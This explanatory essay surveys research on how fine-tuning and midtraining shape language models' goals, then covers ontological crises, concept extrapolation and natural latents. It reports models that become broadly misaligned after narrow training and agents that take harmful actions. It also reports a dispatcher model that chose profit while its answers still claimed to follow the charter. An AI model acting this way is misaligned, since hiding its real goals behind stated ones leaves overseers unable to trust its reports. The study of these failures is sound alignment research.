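The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When the experimenters rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. They also compared the directions in activation space that separated misaligned answers from good ones. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model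 trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

If both kinds of training had activated a single concept of evil, removing either direction should have helped. The results are therefore strong evidence against a single concept, but they are compatible with several bad characters that share some features. Li and colleagues also instructed models to act evil, and found almost no correlation with distance from the training data on average (−0.08). They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply produce an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, and in one of the four it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies to every prompt, so distance from the training data should matter little even if the persona were the same.

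Small changes can be harder to predict. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question leaves its meaning largely unchanged, but it often greatly changed how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict the change. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to predict it did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the experimenters removed that difference, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

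### Choosing the trait in advance

If pretraining affects which trait a model extends, developers might be able to choose the trait by adding to the pretraining. They could do this through midtraining, in which they train the model on more documents, such as articles, manuals and reports, before fine-tuning it to answer users.

In one experiment in *Model Spec midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned models to express a liking for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese. They had first trained some of the models on documents that linked this taste to a concern for affordability, and others on documents that linked it to a love of America. The models tended to extend whichever trait their documents had linked to the taste. The fine-tuning data were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents.

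They also used documents that explained a set of principles for good behaviour, and then tested whether models acting as agents would take harmful actions. They reported these rates:

| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuned on good examples | Documents first, then the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the released models again and got similar figures. Their results for the cheese experiment were more mixed. They pointed out that documents about loving America could make a model more patriotic without any help from the cheese. To separate the two effects, they measured how much the documents changed a trait *T* in models fine-tuned on cheese, and subtracted the change in models without that fine-tuning:

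[*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese)] − [*T*(documents, no cheese) − *T*(no documents, no cheese)].

If the documents affect how a model extends its taste in cheese, the result should be positive. Across six models and both sets of documents, six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were not significant. The largest effect for affordability was 0.20, in Mistral's Nemo model, which showed almost no effect for America (0.01). In Llama, the effect was 0.16 for America and slightly negative for affordability. So the documents sometimes determine which concept a model extends, but it is hard to predict for which model and concept.

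### A few examples against millions of words

Baines and colleagues then tested a model that assigns ships' crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The model can follow a charter, which shares out work by rules that don't involve price, or choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The experimenters trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents describing dispatchers who pursue one of these goals. They next taught it to follow ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both goals lead to the same choice. Finally, they gave it assignments where the goals conflict.

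In a second version, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other goal.

| Goal in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | How often the model followed the goal in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all fit both goals | 90% |
| Charter | 2% fit only profit | 13% |
| Profit | all fit both goals | 92% |
| Profit | 2% fit only the charter | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined which trait the model extended. A few conflicting examples then undid much of this effect, and the experimenters found the same sensitivity with other model sizes and with more or fewer documents.

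This surprised them, but a good learner might do the same. "Maximise profit" fits all 8,192 examples in the second row, while "follow the charter" fits only 8,028. The documents work like a prior probability, which should give way to evidence that separates the hypotheses. Moving the coin in 2% of levels had a similarly large effect on the CoinRun agents, although those rare examples corrected the goal rather than corrupting it. A training method can't respond strongly to rare good examples and ignore rare bad ones unless the learner has some other way to distinguish them.

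The result is still a problem for developers, because real training data contain mistakes. The switch to profit would also be hard to notice, because the model's answers in conversation still recited the charter and described it as preferring to follow rules, about as often as the answers of the model that had not switched. These answers were therefore a poor guide to the model's choices.

The documents gave some protection in other tests. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a set of examples that was 98% good and 2% bad. The model then took harmful actions 31% of the time if it had first been trained on the documents about good behaviour, and 65% of the time if it had not. But when 20% of the examples were bad, the model trained on the documents took harmful actions as often as it had before any of this training.

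### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers also hope that midtraining will carry over to cases that their fine-tuning examples never cover. The charter has seven clauses that can decide who gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that followed the charter, but a model could get every example right using only five of the clauses. The midtraining documents were therefore its main source for the other two. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of these two clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

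In another test, the documents described "Python 4", an invented programming language. Fine-tuning on examples of four of its rules made the models less likely to follow four other rules that the examples left out. Baines and colleagues found this surprising, but the examples may have taught the models that ordinary Python was correct except where the examples showed a different rule.

With ambiguous assignments, the charter documents had a much weaker effect on a Gemma model that was then trained by reward than on one that was then trained on sample answers. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

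OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar loss of influence. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and a copy on documents about systems that behave badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They did not differ consistently in realistic conversations, and their average scores as agents were not significantly different.

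These results make it risky to rely on documents to settle cases that later training leaves open, but they don't rule out better forms of midtraining. OpenAI tested only one kind of document and used no safety training. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once and expect that leading companies have more effective methods.

### Shared concepts and the choice among them

These experiments may show that pretraining on human text gives models a common set of human concepts, which makes their behaviour predictable. The best evidence is that, before fine-tuning begins, researchers can find the relevant features and predict which prompts will later draw harmful answers. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice also produced similar changes inside the same model. A model that had learned to harm users only on odd-numbered days would also fit the insecure-code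 examples if they had no dates, but people have little use for that concept, so a model is unlikely to learn it from their writing. However, few of the tests could have detected such a trait.

On the other reading, human text still leaves open which human concept the examples evoke. The cheese experiment supports this most directly, since affordability and patriotism are both familiar ideas and the same fine-tuning could lead to either. The insecure code experiment also supports it, because the same programs led to broad misalignment or to almost none, depending on why users asked for them.

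The two readings are compatible, because a short list of familiar concepts can still contain several that fit. A short list makes prediction easier, but the measurements so far don't show which concept on it a model will extend. Li and colleagues had already decided to look for harmful answers when they predicted where a model would give them. Their method would not have given anyone a reason to ask the model trained on old bird names about the telegraph. To predict its answer, someone would first have had to think of the 19th century as a concept the names might evoke, and then find out whether the model could reach that concept more easily than the style of an old book about birds.

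## Mass and diamonds: concepts whose theory is replaced

The model trained on old bird names extended a familiar concept to new subjects. Scientists sometimes have to extend a concept after learning that the theory behind it was wrong. An AI system whose goal depends on such a theory would face the same problem, and would also have to act on its answer.

### Which mass Newton meant

Isaac Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to Einstein's special relativity, no quantity has both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two successors to Newton's concept. A body's rest mass, *m*₀, is its inertial mass when it is not moving, and all observers agree on it. Its relativistic mass depends on its speed *v* and the speed of light *c*:

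*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. At the speeds Newton knew about, rest mass and relativistic mass are almost identical. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 km per second, and its two masses differ by about five parts in a billion.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that no fact settles which of these quantities Newton's word "mass" denoted. Each makes one of Newton's central claims true and another false:

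| Newtonian claim | If "mass" denotes rest mass | If "mass" denotes relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | true | false |
| A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball | true | true |

Field proposed that "mass" partially referred to both quantities, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. This avoids saying that the word denoted nothing, which would mean that Newton said nothing true about the cannonball. On Field's view, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The first two claims in the table are therefore neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false, because each reading makes one of them false. This explains how Newton's theory could be mistaken even though neither claim was false.

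Field returned to the example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. People before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, and used "heavier than" almost entirely for objects on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also has more weight. If a rock on the Moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on Earth, there is no fact about which rock is heavier in their sense of the word.

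Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass, because it doesn't depend on the observer. This is a reason to use the word that way now, but it doesn't show that Newton meant rest mass rather than relativistic mass, since he relied on both.

Another reply, which applies to every claim of indeterminacy, is that Newton's word either denoted rest mass or did not, and whichever is the case is a fact, even if nobody can discover it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this kind of reasoning about vague words such as "rich". Field finds the conclusion unbelievable. Nobody can discover some facts, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but a hidden fact about what Newton's word denoted would be very different because nothing in his use of the word would make it so.

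Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that it is often unclear which assumptions help define a scientific term, but that this does not normally make its reference indeterminate. Mass looks like an exception, because relativity supplies two real quantities that each fit part of the definition. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, proposes that a term refers if one can specify its referent within the range where the theory makes accurate predictions. This would explain why Newton could talk successfully about mass without knowing about relativity. It would not obviously determine which of the two quantities the term referred to, because they agree wherever Newton's theory is accurate.

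Present-day terms may be indeterminate in the same way. Field notes that physicists expect some quantities in Einstein's theory of gravity to make no sense at very small scales, though nobody knows what will replace them. The philosopher Stephen Leeds accepted that the terms of past theories can be indeterminate but denied that ours can be. His view is hard to maintain for anyone who thinks our theories will also turn out to be partly false.

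### An agent that makes diamonds

Physicists can calculate every prediction using either of the two successors to mass, so it matters little which one they call "mass". The choice of successor may matter more for an agent with a goal. Suppose that designers tell an agent to make as many diamonds as possible and define a diamond as carbon atoms in a certain lattice. The agent then adopts a physics in which atoms are patterns in quantum fields rather than basic objects.

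For an ordinary gemstone, the agent can look for the pattern that people used to call carbon atoms. But in the cores of some old stars, carbon and oxygen nuclei form a crystal while the electrons move freely instead of belonging to particular atoms. If a carbon nucleus alone counts as a carbon atom, such a star contains far more carbon in a lattice than the whole Earth does, but if the nucleus must have its own electrons, the star contains none. The designers' definition did not distinguish between these readings, and the agent would act very differently depending on which it adopted.

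de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables in terms of which an agent models the world, and the agent's goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. De Blanc's own example is an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since these reports don't change with the theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent might satisfy its sensors by tampering with them.

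His method translates the goal instead. The agent's utility function *U* assigns a value to each state of the old model. The method finds a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one and values each new state at *U*(φ(state)). The map can be probabilistic. For example, if a new state corresponds to one old state with 70% probability and another with 30%, its value is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

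To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. Someone could predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The method chooses both maps to minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ),

plus the same terms with the models swapped. Here *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ give the probabilities of the next state after action *x* in the old and new models, *A*₀ and *A*₁ give the probabilities of what the agent sees, and *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

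De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. The best of ten runs gave the map in the table. The last column shows what the same map implies for an agent that had wanted to be on the second square.

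| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would expect the answer for the right end. For the second square, it is much less clear that the middle of the new corridor should be worth half as much. If the designers wanted the agent one step from the left wall, the middle is worth nothing, but if they wanted it in the left half of the corridor, half might be about right. The map depends only on how states lead to one another and what the agent sees in them, so it can't take into account why the designers valued a state.

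A similar problem arises if an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions and finds that there are really a hundred. If each old position corresponds to ten new ones, the agent is indifferent among those ten, though moving further still seems better. De Blanc's probabilities can smooth out some of the jumps in value between one group of ten and the next. In general, though, someone has to make a further value judgement about which ways of filling in the values are preferable.

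De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large ones. A crisis also may not take this form, because an agent whose probabilities and goals are all about atoms could never conclude that there are no atoms. It would instead look for some arrangement of atoms that could produce its strange observations, or become more and more confused. Today's AI systems learn their concepts rather than receiving them from a programmer, so they have no original definition to translate. Their designers still need to know what the system's present concepts imply for the goal they had in mind, and can't assume that the system models the world with the same variables they do.

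### When the features of a concept come apart

Stuart Armstrong treats scientific revolutions as extreme cases of a common kind of change. For example, before the 20th century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because a person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Once surgeons could stop a heart and restart it, these features no longer went together. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), describes a hypothetical police AI that uses the old definition and arrests heart surgeons for causing many deaths.

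They call this kind of change model splintering. They call the response concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or something else that people value, they call it value extrapolation. They hold that all concepts outside mathematics can splinter, because people define them by collections of features that merely tend to occur together.

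"As much of its meaning as possible" suggests that there is one best extension. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong said this is only sometimes true. He thinks inertial mass had only one real candidate for a successor, though he allowed that physicists may have discarded others along the way. This is the opposite of Field's view. "Temperature" has two descendants, the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no clear descendants in physics, although the old theory's prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

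Armstrong suggests that an extrapolation is unique when the old concept approximated a simple underlying one. That is common in physics, but he sees no reason to expect it of human values. He also thinks a learner's data can narrow the choice of extrapolation. Suppose a classifier's labelled images each show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the left half of either digit would classify the images equally well. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful question is whether the label depends on the upper or the lower digit. If they include digits with mismatched halves, the half-digits are candidates too. The data show which features can vary independently, but not which of them the labeller cared about.

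When several candidates remain, Armstrong proposes that the agent be conservative and seek a result that is good according to all of them. One way is to add the logarithms of the amounts that each candidate values. Suppose the agent can divide its effort between ordinary diamonds and star crystals. If it produces *a* diamonds per unit of effort and *b* crystals, and spends a share *s* on diamonds, it maximises

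log(*as*) + log(*b*(1 − *s*)).

The best share is one half, even if star crystals are a million times easier to make. An agent that added the two amounts would make only star crystals.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates have nothing in common. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it to stay high, or to be high only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Beyond that length, whatever is good under one candidate is bad under the other. Armstrong replied that conservatism is a placeholder for a full method, and that an agent should ignore candidates that reverse for no reason, as people ignore "grue".

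Filan asked how a program would know to ignore these strange candidates. Armstrong gave three reasons: they are more complex, the rest of human values don't behave like this, and people would say they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain gets longer. He doesn't want to rely much on complexity, and he grants that what people say is evidence of their values only if we assume something about how the two are connected. His answer is reasonable advice for designers, but it adds human judgements about which changes matter rather than identifying a fact in the original preferences that rules out the strange candidate.

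### Values that no experiment can test

In 2026, Armstrong argued that AI systems need a separate mechanism for extending values to new cases. A system can test its factual concepts against the world and drop those that don't help it predict. It might come to model people as collections of atoms and drop the concept of a human. But if it is supposed to protect humans, it needs a replacement for that concept, whether or not the replacement helps it predict, and it can't find out by experiment what the replacement should be. Armstrong therefore expects that better prediction alone won't lead a system to extend values correctly, and argues that designers should build in a way of doing so from the start.

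The case of mass supports half of this. Experiments with fast particles showed that Newton's theory was wrong but not which quantity should be called "mass", so factual concepts also leave a choice. A physicist can make that choice by convention and lose nothing, but an agent that chooses the wrong successor to "diamond" or "human" pursues the wrong goal.

One objection to Armstrong's programme is that any system capable of doing science could already handle the problem. On finding a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, it would notice that its rewards fitted two goals and would try to decide between them, for example by asking someone. This seems right for a system that wants to do what its designers meant. But a system that already wants to reach the end of the level has no reason to ask, even if it understands that the designers wanted the coin.

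Other readers asked how anyone would check that a system was extending values correctly. Armstrong answered that developers could test this, and to some extent prove it, if they had a good theory of generalisation, but no one has such a theory yet. He agrees that a system can extend its skills without extending its values, and concedes that he knows no way to improve how it extends values without also improving how it extends skills. His research could therefore make AI systems more dangerous as well as more reliable.

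The evidence that any of these methods works is thin. Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, announced an algorithm that explored CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins but no rewards, and worked out that its training fitted two goals. In the new levels, an ordinary trained agent succeeded slightly more often than one that alternated between walking and jumping to the right. An agent that pursued both goals had twice the ordinary agent's lead over this simple one, and an agent that a person told once which goal was correct had more than four times that lead. The result is promising, but the new levels already separated the coin from the end of the level, and the company did not explain in its announcement how the algorithm found its candidate goals. Armstrong has declined to share all the details of his later plans.

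Armstrong also tried to show that current language models lack the ability he has in mind. In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken to Claude Fable 5 as someone's "fellow", small, pale and a bit stupid, and the model concluded that it was human. Its answer mentioned the Diogenes story but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was the chicken. But a single prompt is weak evidence, and this one was designed to mislead. Many people would probably fail the same test. One reader pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a short description.

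### Concepts that survive translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the strongest case that some concepts are not language-relative. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

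Their answer requires dividing the observations into parts, such as *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent given Λ. For someone who knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin is one of two kinds, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice flips it 2,000 times and splits the flips into two batches of 1,000. Many heads in one batch make many heads in the other likely, unless she already knows the coin's kind, in which case the batches are independent. Either batch also reveals the kind with near certainty, since a coin of one kind would almost never produce a batch typical of the other. The coin's kind is therefore a natural latent, to a very good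 approximation.

Bob might instead think about how the metal is distributed inside the coin. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if his latent also makes the batches independent, it must determine the kind of coin. If it did not, someone who knew Bob's latent would still be unsure of the kind but could learn it from any one batch. The batches would then always agree about something uncertain, so they could not be independent.

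The converse also holds. Bob could use the first batch itself as his latent, because anyone who knows that batch learns nothing more about it from the other. So Alice can be certain of a translation only if the first batch alone determines her latent. The same argument applies to the second batch, so the latents for which she has this guarantee are exactly the natural ones.

The theorem allows small errors. In the worked example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the question is whether most flips in a batch are heads. Two batches of 1,000 usually give the same answer, except when the bias is close to one half. An observer who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the answer to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy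 error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

This makes some ontological crises look less serious. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. Small regions of a gas in equilibrium indicate the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of regions that are not too close together are nearly independent. If a quantum theory makes the same predictions about these regions and its variables explain what they have in common, those variables determine the temperature. De Blanc's thermostat could then keep its goal even if its model no longer included atoms.

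Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories. For Newton's mass, this would guarantee that relativity contains enough information to recover the mass of slow bodies, which it does. It would not determine whether to use rest mass or relativistic mass for fast bodies, because both give the right value for slow bodies, where the two theories agree.

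### What Alice and Bob must already share

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Suppose *X*₁ is the colour of emeralds first examined before 2030, and *X*₂ the colour of those first examined later. A speaker who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" make different predictions about *X*₂, so the theorem does not apply to them. If they agreed about *X*₂, there would be no riddle. The theorem therefore shows that vocabulary may not matter much between agents who expect the same things, but it does not show which expectations are right.

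Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observations. Suppose Bob keeps the first batch of flips but replaces the second with a list of whether each flip matches the corresponding flip in the first. His two lists contain the same information as Alice's, because either pair can be converted into the other. But flips match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) for both kinds of coin, so Bob can't learn the kind of coin from the list of matches alone, and the kind of coin is therefore natural in Alice's division but not in his.

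This is Miller's weather trick applied to parts of the data instead of basic words. Alice's division is more sensible, since each batch consists of events at a particular time. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, although their proof doesn't require this. If such divisions are objectively privileged, much as Lewis thought natural properties are, natural latents would be a good way to build objective concepts from them, but the theorem does not supply the division.

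Natural latents also don't always exist, and agents who share one still have to find out which of their words refers to it. The theorem doesn't determine which concepts an agent will value, so a system could represent "carbon lattice" exactly as people do and still want something else. If its designers did give it a goal defined by that concept, they would know that a successor with better physics could compute the concept within the range where the two theories agree, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the successor valued it.

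### Whether different networks form the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds usually arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already singled out most of the things it might mean. Researchers can find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks and can often merge parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed that networks trained in different ways are converging on the same representation of the world.

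In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues provided evidence for this idea using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both, even when the models had different architectures and training data. This would be very difficult unless the models arranged texts in similar ways. However, all the models had learned from human writing, so the similarity may come as much from how people write about the world as from the world itself.

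Akarsh Kumar and colleagues found a clear counterexample the same year, though on a much smaller scale. They compared networks that draw the same picture. Some had evolved over many generations as visitors to a website chose which images to breed from, and others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. The outputs were practically identical, but the networks organised the picture very differently internally. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single parameter could open and close the mouth. The trained networks had no such tidy structure.

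These networks were tiny and each drew one picture, so the result is weak evidence about how large models represent the world. It also doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents, which guarantees only that one agent's variables determine the other's concept, possibly through a calculation too complicated for a simple probe to find. An engineer who wants to point a system's goal at diamonds needs the concept to be easy to locate and to give the intended answer for unusual cases such as star crystals. Translating embeddings of ordinary documents is a good test of the first requirement, but it would rarely involve a case where two concepts of diamond disagree.
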